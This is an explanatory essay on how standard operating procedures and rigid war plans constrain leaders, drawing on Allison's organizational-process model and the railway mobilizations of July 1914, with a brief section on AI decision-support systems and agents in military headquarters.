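# Standard operating procedures, rigid war plans and automated execution in war

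## Standard procedures, war plans and the ways they become rigid

A war plan is a prepared set of orders that joins many military routines into one operation against a named opponent. Staffs write these plans in peacetime, often years before a crisis, so political leaders who turn to them may find that none quite fits. Armed forces are now moving parts of this work into artificial intelligence (AI) systems. This could make plans harder to stop, because software that starts each step as soon as the last one ends leaves people less time to intervene. It could also make plans easier to change, because software that redrafts a plan quickly removes one of the main reasons for sticking with a bad one. The effect depends on what makes plans rigid in the first place, so the literature on routines and war is still the place to start, even though most of it is decades older than these systems.

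### From routines to war plans

A standard operating procedure, or routine for short, is a fixed way of doing a recurring task, which people learn in advance so that many can act together without fresh instructions. Large forces need routines. Moving a brigade a few hundred kilometers takes drivers, fuel crews, engineers who check the bridges, military police at the junctions and signallers who keep everyone in touch, and most of these people never meet. Each can do their job because the others will do theirs in the expected way at the expected time.

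A set of small routines that are rehearsed together to produce a recognizable action, such as engaging an enemy unit or setting up a field hospital, is usually called a program. The programs that an organization has ready for one type of activity make up its repertoire. A war plan sequences programs from several organizations and assigns them times and places. For example, the air force must silence the radars by a certain hour because transport aircraft will fly over in the next hour. The more tightly the steps depend on one another, the further a change to one of them spreads. The railway schedules of 1914 are the standard example.

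In ordinary cases, people following a routine do better on average than equally talented people who have the same time but think each case through afresh. In unusual cases they can do much worse, and critical cases tend to be unusual. A fire company goes to fires every week, so it can correct its routine, but an army may carry out its main war plan once in a generation or never. It therefore learns about the plan's faults mostly from exercises that its own staff designed.

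### The organizational-process model

The standard account of how routines limit leaders comes from the American political scientist Graham Allison. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) explained the American decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962 in three ways. One treats the government as a rational actor choosing the best means to its ends, and another treats policy as the result of bargaining among officials. The remaining one, the organizational-process model, treats government action as the output of large organizations following their routines.

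The argument begins with the division of labor. No leader can watch every side of foreign affairs, so governments divide problems among separate organizations and must give each one some power over its part. A navy then sees a crisis as a naval matter. Its officers gather their own information, recruit and promote their own people and defend their own budget, and over the years they form stable views about what is important.

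Organizations also prepare for a few standard scenarios rather than trying to estimate the odds of everything that might happen. In the 1960s, the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command kept designing its aircraft and training its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although limited wars such as Vietnam made supporting ground troops the more likely job.

Leaders in a crisis have to work with the procedures their organizations have already learned. They can decide which organization will run which program, and where, and they can make small changes, but they cannot order something that nobody has rehearsed and expect it to go as designed. China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 is an example. Chinese leaders could choose to intervene only because they already had trained and equipped armies that were able to reach North Korea. Once they gave the order, platoons and companies advanced and fired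 according to the army's existing drill, whatever the leaders had in mind.

The model therefore predicts that what an organization does tomorrow will differ only marginally from what it does today. Larger changes tend to follow a long period of tight budgets, a large increase in funding under leaders who are set on change, or a failure so plain that outsiders step in and replace people. The model also implies that operations requiring several organizations to coordinate very precisely will often go wrong, and that leaders will hear about it late because each organization reports on its own part of the problem in its own way.

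Later writers took these ideas into psychology and the study of war. John Steinbruner, in *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974), described decision-makers who watch a few signals and pick from a learned set of responses without weighing outcomes, much as a thermostat reacts to temperature. On that view, the narrowing happens in leaders' minds as well as in the organizations below them. Levy (1986), in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War*, examined the link between routines and the outbreak of war, which is harder to establish than a routine's effect on how a blockade is carried out. A routine can distort the execution of a decision without affecting whether war breaks out. To count as a cause, it has to close off an alternative that leaders would otherwise have taken, or alarm the other side into acting.

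### Leaders choose the routines, and routines need not be simple

An early objection was that this view excuses leaders too easily. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, called the picture of a president trapped by his own bureaucracy "misleading, dangerous, and compelling", dangerous because voters cannot sensibly punish officials for what the bureaucracy did. Presidents appoint the heads of the large departments, decide who gets a hearing, influence budgets, and can move a task to another agency or create a new one for it. Krasner argued that when bureaucracies make policy by themselves, it is because the president was not paying attention. Krasner also cited President Nixon's then-recent visit to China and new economic policy as changes that a model of marginal adjustment could not have predicted.

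Krasner's most useful point for the study of war plans, made almost in passing, is that leaders can break programs into their component routines and recombine them. This takes time and effort, and he says leaders decide whether to make that effort. The point weakens his argument more than he seems to intend, because in a crisis there may not be enough time. He concedes that a president in a hurry may have to accept options that he could have improved with more time. He also finds Allison more persuasive on how organizations carry out policy than on how leaders choose it. His argument therefore holds mainly for peacetime, when leaders settle which routines will be available in a crisis. It is still a serious objection to accounts in which a general's timetable overruled helpless statesmen, though it assumes that the statesmen had looked at the timetable.

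Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, came at the model from another side. They grant that people in organizations follow simple rules, and deny that simple behavior follows from this. One of their illustrations is arithmetical. Suppose an agency derives each decision, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, from the previous one by the rule

x(t+1) = 3.7 · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

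The rule is entirely deterministic. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, then 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913 and 0.293, and it never settles down. Somebody who saw only the numbers would probably take them for random. Simple rules can also combine in a vast number of ways. Chess has six kinds of piece, each with a few legal moves, yet it allows more games than people could ever play, and a navy has more kinds of piece than chess does. Simple rules can also lead to new ones. A standing rule that gives research a tenth of the defense budget will produce a stream of new weapons, each with its own procedures.

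Organizations can also be smarter than the people in them. They can work on many parts of a problem at once, which one person cannot, and they can reduce the risk of failure by duplicating work. Bendor and Hammond cite the US Navy's Polaris missile program, in which several teams worked independently on the same key component. If each of n teams has a probability p of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three teams that each have a 50 percent chance, this is 87.5 percent.

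Bendor and Hammond trace the disagreement to what organizations are being compared with. Herbert Simon, whose work of the 1940s underlies the field, started from individuals with limited powers of thought and saw routines as a help to them. He wrote that habit frees attention for whatever is new in a situation, and his examples included an army battalion, a football team and a fire company. Allison compared organizations with a perfectly rational actor, and by that standard they were bound to look clumsy. Bendor and Hammond ask how good the American response in 1962 would have been if everyone had had to invent the procedures on the spot.

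It is less clear how far this applies to war plans. The number sequence shows that rule-bound behavior can be hard to predict, but if anything that makes it harder for a leader to control his forces. The chess argument matters more. If programs recombine freely, even a short repertoire contains a great many possible plans. But a chess player can move a piece at once and knows exactly where it will stand, whereas military programs compete for the same roads, aircraft and fuel, so somebody has to check that a new combination works. This checking takes the time and effort Krasner mentioned. If it took much less, the chess comparison would fit war planning better than it did in 1992, and AI could probably make the largest difference here.

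David Welch reassessed the evidence in 1992 and doubted that routines had bound leaders as tightly as the organizational-process model implies. Allison and Zelikow replied to two decades of criticism in 1999, in the second edition of *Essence of Decision*, which Allison had first published in 1971. They renamed the model the "organizational behavior" model and gave more weight to what organizations make possible, alongside what they rule out. Hood (2020), in *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, notes that they also hold that their analysis applies below the level of national strategy, to bodies such as armed forces that work in unpredictable surroundings. The historian Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that the new edition left some of the old conceptual problems unresolved. Renaming the model does not settle when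 a leader can alter a program and when he can only accept or reject it as it stands. The exchange suggests that routines constrain leaders most when time is short and nobody outside the staff has examined the plan beforehand.

### Three kinds of rigidity

The word "rigid" covers several different faults that are easily confused. A plan may contain too few options, like a bank's recorded phone menu that offers four choices, none of which fits the caller's problem. A plan may instead be slow or difficult to change. To move one chemistry lesson in a school timetable, for example, the school has to find another free laboratory and teacher, then find new rooms for the classes the lesson displaces. Or a plan may be impossible to halt once it has begun, like a letter already in the postbox. An order that halts or reverses an operation under way is called a recall, and some operations do not allow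 one.

A force can have any one of these problems without the others. It might have a dozen plans but be unable to recall any of them after the first hour, or have only one plan, which its staff could rewrite in a week. The remedies also differ. Extra options have to be prepared in advance, while recall requires working communications and points in the sequence where units wait for confirmation before continuing. Allison's model deals mostly with options and the difficulty of change. It is less useful for halting, which can depend on physics as much as on organization, since an artillery shell cannot be called back once fired.

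### Why military organizations may prefer to attack

Rigid plans are more worrying when they are offensive, and in the early 1980s the political scientists Barry Posen, Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera gave reasons to expect militaries to favor such plans. They described an offensive bias, a preference for plans to attack whatever the strategic situation. Part of the explanation is the dislike of uncertainty that Allison found in all large organizations. An attacker chooses the time and place and can carry out the program its staff has rehearsed, while a defender has to wait and then improvise. Offensives also require larger forces and bigger budgets, and successful ones bring more prestige. Their complexity gives officers an argument for keeping civilians out of the details. People whose profession is to prepare for war also tend to think war likely, which makes striking first look prudent.

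The main example is Europe before the First World War. Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* that every European power adopted an offensive doctrine between 1892 and 1913, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways were making defense easier. The French general Ferdinand Foch even argued that better firearms favored the attack. He calculated that if two thousand men attack one thousand and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets a minute than the defenders. With rifles that fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to ten thousand. But the ratio is two to one in both cases, and the calculation ignores the defenders' cover.

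The belief that attack has the advantage is dangerous even when it is false. Van Evera argues that it gives leaders more reason to mobilize or strike first, conceal their plans and grievances, and hurry their diplomacy. But his evidence also shows that the German chancellor and the French president talked in much the same way as the generals, so the military's organizational interests cannot fully explain the belief. The bias is not universal either. France, one of the cases in Posen's book, settled on a defensive doctrine between the world wars. If attack appeals to staffs partly because it spares them from improvising, then easier replanning should weaken that part of its appeal, but not the part that comes from budgets or prestige.

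### AI in headquarters in late 2026

In late 2026, AI in military headquarters mostly does staff work. It combines data from satellites, drones, intercepted signals and written reports into one picture, and it proposes targets. It also drafts courses of action, which are alternative ways to carry out a mission, in enough detail for a commander to compare them. Software that gathers data and proposes targets or plans for a person to approve is called a decision-support system, and the US military's Maven is the best-known example. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out a series of steps toward a goal, using other software as tools, without a person approving each step. Headquarters use agents for staff tasks such as assembling briefings or checking a draft order against supply figures. A decision-support system may add options and make plans faster to redraft, and a person still gives the order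 to act. But that person may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should cast doubt on it. A commander who approves every proposal effectively has a plan with one option. With agents, the harder problem is stopping them, because the supervisor has to interrupt a sequence of steps that nobody asked him to approve individually.

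## Railway timetables and the outbreak of war in 1914

Arguments about rigid war plans nearly always refer to the summer of 1914. On 28 June an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it on 28 July. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and France was allied with Russia. Russia ordered a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only, on 29 July and a general one the next day. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and Britain entered the war on 4 August after German troops entered Belgium. The continental armies all needed railways to reach their frontiers, and many writers have blamed the railway schedules for how quickly the crisis became a war.

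### How an army mobilized by rail

Mobilization means calling up reservists and equipping units, and deployment means moving those units to the frontier. The German General Staff scheduled both in one military timetable, which it reviewed every year with the railway authorities. According to *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, an online account of the system, the staff built the timetable around a standard train of up to 600 tons. A freight car held 40 men or eight horses. Every train ran at 30 kilometers an hour on the main lines, slow enough to leave some slack for breakdowns. Trains could leave every 20 minutes on a double-tracked line and every 40 minutes on a single track, which also had to carry the returning empty trains.

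Those intervals allow at most 72 trains a day on a double line and 36 on a single one. These limits are reasonably close to the military historian Martin van Creveld's figures in The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, which are 60 and 40 trains a day on the eve of the war, up from 12 and eight in 1870.

*Railroads During Mobilization-5* describes German mobilization and deployment day by day. On the first two days, trains carried reservists to their units and depots while ordinary passenger services kept running. On the third day the railways stopped civilian traffic, and the call-up peaked between then and the fifth day. The timetable listed 20,800 trains for this stage. Deployment began on the evening of the fifth day and lasted until about the fourteenth. Each force traveled along assigned lines to an assembly area near the border.

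An army corps of some 40,000 men needed about 140 trains to move. Nearly half of its 6,010 railway cars carried horses. A corps usually got 20 trains a day, so it needed seven days to assemble, though a few corps with priority got 30 or 40. Some troops from Pomerania and Silesia, in the east, spent up to four days on trains to the western border. After unloading, many units still had to march 50 kilometers or more.

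Other countries did the same on a smaller scale. In *War by train timetable*, the historian Ham puts the French mobilization at about 10,000 trains and the British at 1,000. Even Britain's private railway companies needed their orders in advance. *A fruitful collaboration*, a history of the British army's railway planning, quotes a writer who correctly guessed that the North Eastern Railway kept a secret mobilization timetable ready.

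A rough calculation from these numbers shows why sending a corps somewhere else at a late stage was much more disruptive than an ordinary breakdown. If an accident blocked a double line for two hours, it held up six trains, and a line that ran 60 trains a day with room for 72 could catch up in about half a day. A diverted corps, however, needed 140 free places on another line for its 140 trains. If that line had twelve to spare each day, the corps would take nearly twelve days to pass. The staff could give it another corps's places, but then that corps would be late. The diverted troops would also need food, fodder and ramps for unloading horses at a station where no one expected them, while other units waited for their empty cars to return. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, described the same kind of disorder to the Kaiser on 1 August when he refused to turn the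 army east.

Staffs could make a schedule more flexible if they started early enough. In France, General Joseph Joffre had his planners revise the whole war plan from 1911. By Ham's account, the new plan let him move a corps's unloading point forward, backward or sideways along lines parallel to the front. The German railway department also tried to improve its timetable. In the autumn of 1913 it began recalculating everything for a new assumed train speed of 40 kilometers an hour, and it had not finished when the war began the following summer.

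### The timetable thesis

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor gave the thesis its name. In *War by Timetable* (1969), he wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum of historians and political scientists, quotes a similar line from Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August* (1962). Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away, "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward."

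The argument that railway timetables helped bring about the war starts from Germany's expectation that it would fight France and Russia at once. Its war plan, usually called the Schlieffen Plan after an earlier chief of staff, relied on Germany mobilizing faster than Russia. Most of the army would go west and defeat France while the Russians were still assembling. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not left less time for this, so German generals wanted to start as soon as Russia did. France could not let Germany get far ahead either. An order that one government meant as a warning could therefore make war preparations urgent for several others. Once the trains were moving, redirecting them would have thrown the army into confusion.

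The claim that railway schedules made leaders decide earlier than they otherwise would have is separate from the claim that nobody could alter the schedules once they were running. A government might have to mobilize quickly but still be able to hold its army at the frontier. Germany was least able to do this because its plan included an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège in the first days. The other powers' mobilizations did not require them to start fighting on a particular day. Van Evera points out that mobilizations were not themselves acts of war, although they had effects that led to war.

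### How much a few days mattered

Testing the claim about haste requires knowing how far ahead a government could get by moving first, which Van Evera estimated from the record of the crisis. The powers detected signs of most of their opponents' major secret preparations within roughly 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in one to two days. He puts the largest possible gain at about two to four days, twice the response time, because a government that moved first would be a day or two ahead instead of a day or two behind.

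Between 4 p.m. on 25 July 1914 and 3:26 a.m. on the 26th, the Russian authorities telegraphed orders for preliminary steps that would make a later mobilization faster. The first reports reached Berlin early on the 26th, but German intelligence officers did not conclude that the measures had begun until 4 p.m. on the 27th. General mobilization was much harder to hide. Russia ordered it at 6 p.m. on 30 July, rumors reached Berlin late that night, and the Germans had reliable confirmation at 11:45 the next morning. They ordered their own preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m., roughly 20 hours after the Russian order. The Germans seem to have missed French preparations for about two days.

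Joffre told the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for every day it delayed calling up reservists. On his figures, a delay of two to four days would lose 20 to 48 miles. That was serious for any French government, but it was not the same as losing the war. The French army retreated much farther than that in August 1914 and still stopped the Germans at the Marne.

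Officials at the time described the danger in far more extreme terms. The Russian agriculture minister predicted "a certain catastrophe" if Russia mobilized late, and Moltke warned the Austrians that every hour of delay made matters worse. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, apparently also believed that Russia could mobilize without Germany finding out at once. But the German ambassador then arrived at Sazonov's ministry carrying one of the red posters that called up the reservists.

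Van Evera concludes that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure", and he traces even this to the belief that attackers had the advantage. If a defender can hold his ground against a larger force, a two-day delay does him little harm. The railways made it possible for armies to gain a few days on one another, but they do not explain why leaders thought those days would decide everything.

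Leaders were in a hurry, and their staffs gave them reasons to be, but they could let a day pass when they saw a political advantage in waiting. France put off full mobilization until Germany had sent its ultimatums. Germany held back on 30 July although Moltke was pressing for action, and the Prussian war ministry was reportedly furious about the lost day. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought at one point that Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first, although he argued for speed at other times.

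### The railway race and the decisions for war

Some critics look at the years before the crisis. *War by timetable?* (Stevenson, 1999) examines the competition in railway building, and Ham draws on it. In 1870 Germany had nine lines to the common border and France had four. By 1913 France had 16 and Germany 13. That December, France lent Russia 2.5 billion francs to pay for another 5,330 kilometers of strategic track, which Russia meant to lay by 1918. Moltke regarded the loan as one of the heaviest strategic blows France had dealt Germany since 1871. Ham, citing Stevenson, even writes that the new networks made German plans for a preventive war almost inevitable.

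"Almost inevitable" is probably too strong. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, judged that railways did not lead directly to war but did quicken the competition between states. Still, in July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, listed Russia's strategic railways among the reasons Germany would be weaker in a few years. If this is right, Berlin worried most about the faster schedule Russia would have in 1917 or 1918. Railways would then have helped bring about the war by making German leaders more willing to fight soon, rather than by depriving them of a choice.

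In *Decisions for War, 1914–1917*, Hamilton and Herwig (2004) argue that a group of five to ten people in each capital decided on war, and that they knew their decisions could widen it. This differs from the older "slide" explanation, in which the war was an accident that nobody intended or foresaw. The Tsar and the Kaiser both said no at some point in the crisis, and advisers persuaded each of them to change his mind. This is good evidence that the statesmen were not helpless. But railway schedules could still influence a free decision, since military urgency was one of the advisers' arguments. On 30 July, the Russian chief of staff warned Sazonov that Russia might lose the war before it had drawn its sword.

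The word "plan" is also misleading, according to Hamilton in *War Planning*, who prefers "planning" because staffs kept revising their work and sometimes improvised large changes at the last minute. France went to war with its Plan XVII and Russia with a modified version of its Mobilization Schedule No. 19A. In Italy, where a key decision-maker died during the crisis, two groups of leaders were for a time preparing to carry out different plans. This evidence shows that governments did not simply carry out finished plans. It is weaker evidence against Taylor's argument, because a staff that revises its plan every year may still be unable to change it within a few hours.

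Under Levy's test, the schedules could have caused the war either by removing an alternative or by alarming the other side. For most of the powers, it is hard to name a peaceful course that the government wanted but the railway staff ruled out. The alarm is much easier to document, and the best evidence comes from Russia's preparations in the last week of July.

### Mobilization as a threat and as an obstacle

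In his contribution to the 2017 forum, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that Russian ministers understood the danger of the measures they approved on 24 and 25 July, before Austria-Hungary had declared war. Otherwise, he reasons, they would not have tried to keep the measures secret. German intelligence noticed anyway, and on 28 July Moltke wrote that Germany's military position was getting worse from day to day. The German historian Fritz Fischer, who in the 1960s had blamed Germany for the war, thought the generals were simply eager to start and keep to their timetable. Trachtenberg thinks they were mainly reacting to what they were learning about Russia.

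He then asks whether these military steps overwhelmed a political process that would normally have ended in agreement. Such a process was under way. On 27 July Sazonov spoke of building "a golden bridge" for Austria. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, had expected Russia to back down, but he changed course on 29 July when he learned that it had mobilized against Austria-Hungary. At 3 a.m. on the 30th he demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated solution. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told the Germans on the 29th that Britain would probably fight in a continental war, but that mediation could still give Austria satisfaction. On the 31st Grey was ready to promise that Britain would stand aside if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal, but it was too late because Berlin had already heard about Russia's general mobilization.

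Trachtenberg calls the claim that this mobilization cut the negotiations short "largely correct", but argues that the negotiations had started only because war had become likely. Bethmann had shown little interest in a settlement while he thought the Russians were bluffing, and only a Russian military measure convinced him that they might not be. Grey also became more active only when the danger was obvious. If Russia had made no preparations, there might have been no serious talks for the mobilization to interrupt. The same preparations that persuade an opponent to negotiate may also persuade him that a later war would be worse and that he should fight now. Trachtenberg thinks Bethmann felt both pressures on the night of 29 July, and says that a different outcome is not hard to imagine.

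This is a serious problem for Tuchman's account, in which diplomacy proceeds separately until the army interrupts it. It also makes the effect of a slower timetable uncertain. With another week, governments might have negotiated, or they might have spent most of it waiting for the other side to give way. No government had given much thought to what terms could satisfy Austria and still leave Serbia independent.

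The exact times nevertheless give the timetable thesis some support. Only about fifteen hours passed between Bethmann's demand to Vienna and the Russian order for general mobilization. By waiting another two to four days, Russia would probably have lost some military advantage, though a small one for an army that needed two weeks to assemble. That was a long time for diplomats who had just begun to look for terms. Vienna could have answered Berlin, and Grey's offer could have reached people who could still act on it, though they might not have agreed.

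The political scientist Dale Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker, who replied to Trachtenberg in the same forum, doubt that they would. Copeland argues that it matters how each government ranked the possible outcomes. In his view, Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, because this was perhaps its last chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. France and Russia would have preferred the status quo or a negotiated settlement, and they mobilized because they correctly expected a German attack within days. He therefore considers the exact order of the mobilizations, which others have studied closely, a distraction. Schuker reaches a similar position on different grounds. He accepts that some French and Russian officers talked of fighting sooner rather than later, but says that soldiers had little power in those countries. He argues that only in Germany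 did the governing elite look for an excuse to strike first, and that it did so against a largely hypothetical threat.

If Copeland is right about German preferences, the timetable might explain why the war began in the first days of August, but not why it began at all. Bethmann's telegram of 30 July is hard to reconcile with this view, although Fischer argued that German leaders wanted Russia to look like the aggressor and that late gestures toward peace served that purpose. It is unclear from the documents what Bethmann would have done if Vienna had agreed. Jervis, who introduced the forum, did not take a side, though he thought German fears of a rearmed Russia were not unreasonable. The disagreement is mainly about motives, so better knowledge of the railways would not resolve it. The schedules could have mattered much only if leaders in Berlin and Vienna were still willing to accept something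 short of war.

### Austria-Hungary's movable corps

Austria-Hungary's war plan, which was designed for flexibility, is a test of the claim that nobody could alter the schedules. The empire might have to fight either Serbia alone or both Serbia and Russia, so Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the chief of its general staff, divided the army into three parts. The largest would face Russia in Galicia, the empire's north-eastern province, and a smaller one would guard the Serbian border. The third, a movable group of about twelve divisions, or roughly four corps, would go south to help crush Serbia if Russia stayed out, or to Galicia if Russia came in.

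On 25 July Austria-Hungary ordered mobilization for a war with Serbia alone, which committed the movable group to the south. Russia ordered partial mobilization on 29 July and general mobilization on 30 July. On 31 July Austria-Hungary mobilized the rest of its army, and Conrad now wanted the group in Galicia. His railway officers told him that turning it back would throw the whole deployment into chaos, including the movement of troops already due to go to Galicia. They proposed that the group finish its journey, unload near the Serbian border, and board trains for Galicia once the lines were free. Conrad agreed. The group began to leave for Galicia only in the second half of August, after some of its units had already fought the Serbs.

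*The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, reports that four railway lines ran to the areas bordering Serbia and could together carry 112 trains a day. If an Austro-Hungarian corps needed as many trains as a German one, moving four corps would have filled those lines for five days. Russia could send 260 trains a day to its own deployment zones.

The staff had prepared for both wars, but it had to choose between them on 25 July, four days before Russia ordered even a partial mobilization. Once the group had started south, the other plan still existed on paper, but using it meant rebuilding a schedule that other armies were already following.

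The late information only partly excuses Vienna. As Hamilton notes, Austro-Hungarian leaders knew how Russia was likely to respond, which is why they secured a promise of German support before they moved. Moltke also asked them at the last minute to put their main strength against Russia, and at first they refused. Conrad sent the group to Serbia even though he had good reason to expect war with Russia.

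Austria-Hungary broke off its Serbian campaign with the enemy undefeated, and in Galicia it lost a third of its forces. Hamilton blames the defeat in Galicia on a hopelessly mismanaged offensive, so the missing divisions can account for only part of it. Conrad would have done better to hold the group in the interior, where it could still be sent by rail to either front, until Russia's intentions were clear. Adding a third or fourth destination to the plan would not have helped. Waiting would have meant attacking Serbia several days later with a weaker force, and Conrad was one of the generals who believed that every day was of far-reaching importance.

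## Russia's missing partial mobilization and plans with a single option

Austria-Hungary had prepared for two different wars and committed itself to one of them too early. In Russia and Germany, political leaders asked at the height of the crisis for something their staffs had not prepared. The Russian foreign minister wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary but not Germany, and for a few hours on 1 August the Kaiser wanted to fight Russia but not France. In both capitals the generals replied that the army could not improvise these changes.

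### The proposal of November 1912

Russia had already considered mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary during the Balkan crisis of 1912. Van Evera recounts that the Russian army was horrified to discover that Austria-Hungary had mobilized in Galicia without Russian intelligence noticing. In response, the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, proposed that November to mobilize the Kiev military district and part of the Warsaw district. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that other governments would treat this as a mobilization whatever Russia called it. The Tsar dropped the idea and instead kept the oldest conscripts in uniform for some extra months.

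According to Kokovtsov, Sukhomlinov told him that war was unavoidable and that Russia would benefit from starting it soon. Trachtenberg, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, doubts that Sukhomlinov meant it. In July 1914 Sukhomlinov again took a hard line in official meetings but privately made sure Sazonov knew how weak the army was. Whatever Sukhomlinov believed, the General Staff had learned in 1912 that the government might want to mobilize against Austria-Hungary alone, and it had 20 months to prepare for the next request.

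### From 24 to 30 July 1914

On 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum to Serbia, the Russian ministers agreed in principle to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts if events required it. They left out Warsaw, which bordered on Germany as well as Austria-Hungary, so that Germany would not feel threatened. Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the General Staff only since March, told Sazonov that the army could do it, but Sergei Dobrorolsky, the head of the mobilization section, had doubts.

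The Tsar confirmed the decision on 25 July. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Russian Empire*, he ordered all the districts of European Russia on 26 July to prepare for war. Units recalled men from leave, checked their equipment and loaded ammunition and rations, but they did not call up reservists. Some historians regard this as a secret mobilization. Against that view, Tarasov (2023), in *Мобилизация как провокация?* ("Mobilization as Provocation?"), cites work by Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning, who found no orders on 24 and 25 July to send units toward the border and no rail movements of units in that direction.

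Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Sazonov announced that Russia would begin its partial mobilization the next day. He wanted to show Vienna that Russia was serious and to offset Austria-Hungary's preparations. According to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*, he also warned the German ambassador in advance and urged a conference of the other powers as the last hope of avoiding war.

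The officers told the ministers only at this point that they had no plan for a partial mobilization. General Anton Denikin later called the partial mobilization a "pure improvisation". Sukhomlinov warned the Tsar that the army would need a long time to restore normal conditions before it could mobilize anyone else, and Yanushkevich told Sazonov that a general mobilization would be impossible once a partial one had begun. In *Russian mobilization*, an extract from the French ambassador's memoirs, a foreign ministry official explains that if Russia mobilized the 13 corps meant to face Austria-Hungary, and Germany entered the war the next day, Russia would be unable to defend Poland or the border with East Prussia.

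On 29 July the Tsar agreed to a general mobilization, and Dobrorolsky went around the capital collecting the ministers' signatures. He found the interior minister praying in his office. The navy minister could not believe what he was reading and said the fleet was in no state to fight Germany. That evening, as clerks at the central telegraph office were preparing to send the order, the Tsar changed his mind after a telegram from the Kaiser, and Yanushkevich telephoned to stop the order. The order for partial mobilization went out around midnight instead. The next afternoon Sazonov persuaded the Tsar to return to general mobilization, then told Yanushkevich he could smash his telephone so that nobody could cancel the order again.

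The officers' advice was less absolute than it sounded. Tarasov reports that in a later version of his memoirs, Dobrorolsky explained that the army could have mobilized the four districts without delay. But he thought that if it then had to mobilize everyone else, the result might be a logistical catastrophe. So what the army lacked was a plan for moving from a partial mobilization to a general one. Ministers could have accepted that risk if they had been sure Germany would stay out, but nobody in St. Petersburg was sure.

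Dobrorolsky is also often quoted as saying that after the ministers' meetings war was "already a decided thing". Tarasov shows that this wording comes from the French and German translations. The Russian original is impersonal and fatalistic, closer to "war was already a foregone conclusion", and could even mean that Germany had settled the matter. Tarasov also suspects that hindsight coloured the remark, because Dobrorolsky liked to present himself as the one officer who had foreseen war with Germany from the start. The remark is therefore poor evidence that the Russian government had chosen war by 25 July, or that the partial mobilization was a sham.

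### The options Russia did have

Russia's war plan did contain a choice. *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (Sergeev 2014) describes how the General Staff arrived at it. The mobilization schedule of 1910 was defensive and assembled the armies well back from the border. Several generals criticized it but disagreed about what should replace it. Mikhail Alekseev, of the Kiev district, wanted to advance on Budapest and then Vienna. Yuri Danilov, the quartermaster-general, wanted to strike East Prussia while most of the German army was fighting in France. In 1912 the generals compromised on attacking both Austria-Hungary and Germany.

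The new schedule had two variants. Variant A, for a war in which Germany sent its main forces against France, put four Russian armies against Austria-Hungary and two against Germany. Variant G, for a war in which Germany turned on Russia first, put three against each. The two variants sent only one army, the Fourth, to different fronts, and both included an attack on East Prussia. Because both assumed war with Germany, neither was useful to a foreign minister who hoped Germany would stay out.

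### The Kaiser asks to turn east

For years the German General Staff had kept a second deployment plan of the kind the Kaiser wanted. The *Grosser Ostaufmarsch*, or "great eastern deployment", would have sent most of the army against Russia. In 1913 Moltke had the staff stop updating it. From then on the only current plan began with an attack on France, even if Germany's quarrel was with Russia.

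On the afternoon of 1 August the Kaiser signed the order for general mobilization. Shortly afterward the German ambassador in London reported by telegram that he had understood from Grey that Britain would stay neutral, and would keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke that the whole army would march east. Moltke answered: "Your Majesty, it cannot be done. The deployment of millions cannot be improvised." He said the army would arrive as a disorganized mob without supplies. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, who had been chief of staff in the wars of 1866 and 1870, would have given him a different answer. They eventually agreed that the army would assemble in the west as planned and send strong forces east afterward. Conrad's railway officers had given similar advice about the troops on their way to Serbia.

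A division at Trier was due to enter Luxembourg that evening to seize its railways. Bethmann said this must not happen while the British offer was open. The Kaiser had an adjutant send an order to stop it, which Moltke refused to sign. According to Tuchman, a company of infantry had already taken the railway station at Ulflingen, just over the border, at about seven o'clock. Half an hour later more soldiers drove up and told the company there had been a mistake, and the company left. Late that night the Kaiser learned that the ambassador had misunderstood Grey, and he told Moltke to do as he liked. German troops occupied Luxembourg the next day.

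The German army could recall its advance into Luxembourg during the first operation of the war because a messenger in a car was enough to bring back a company. Moltke said, however, that the army could not turn east, which would have required a new timetable.

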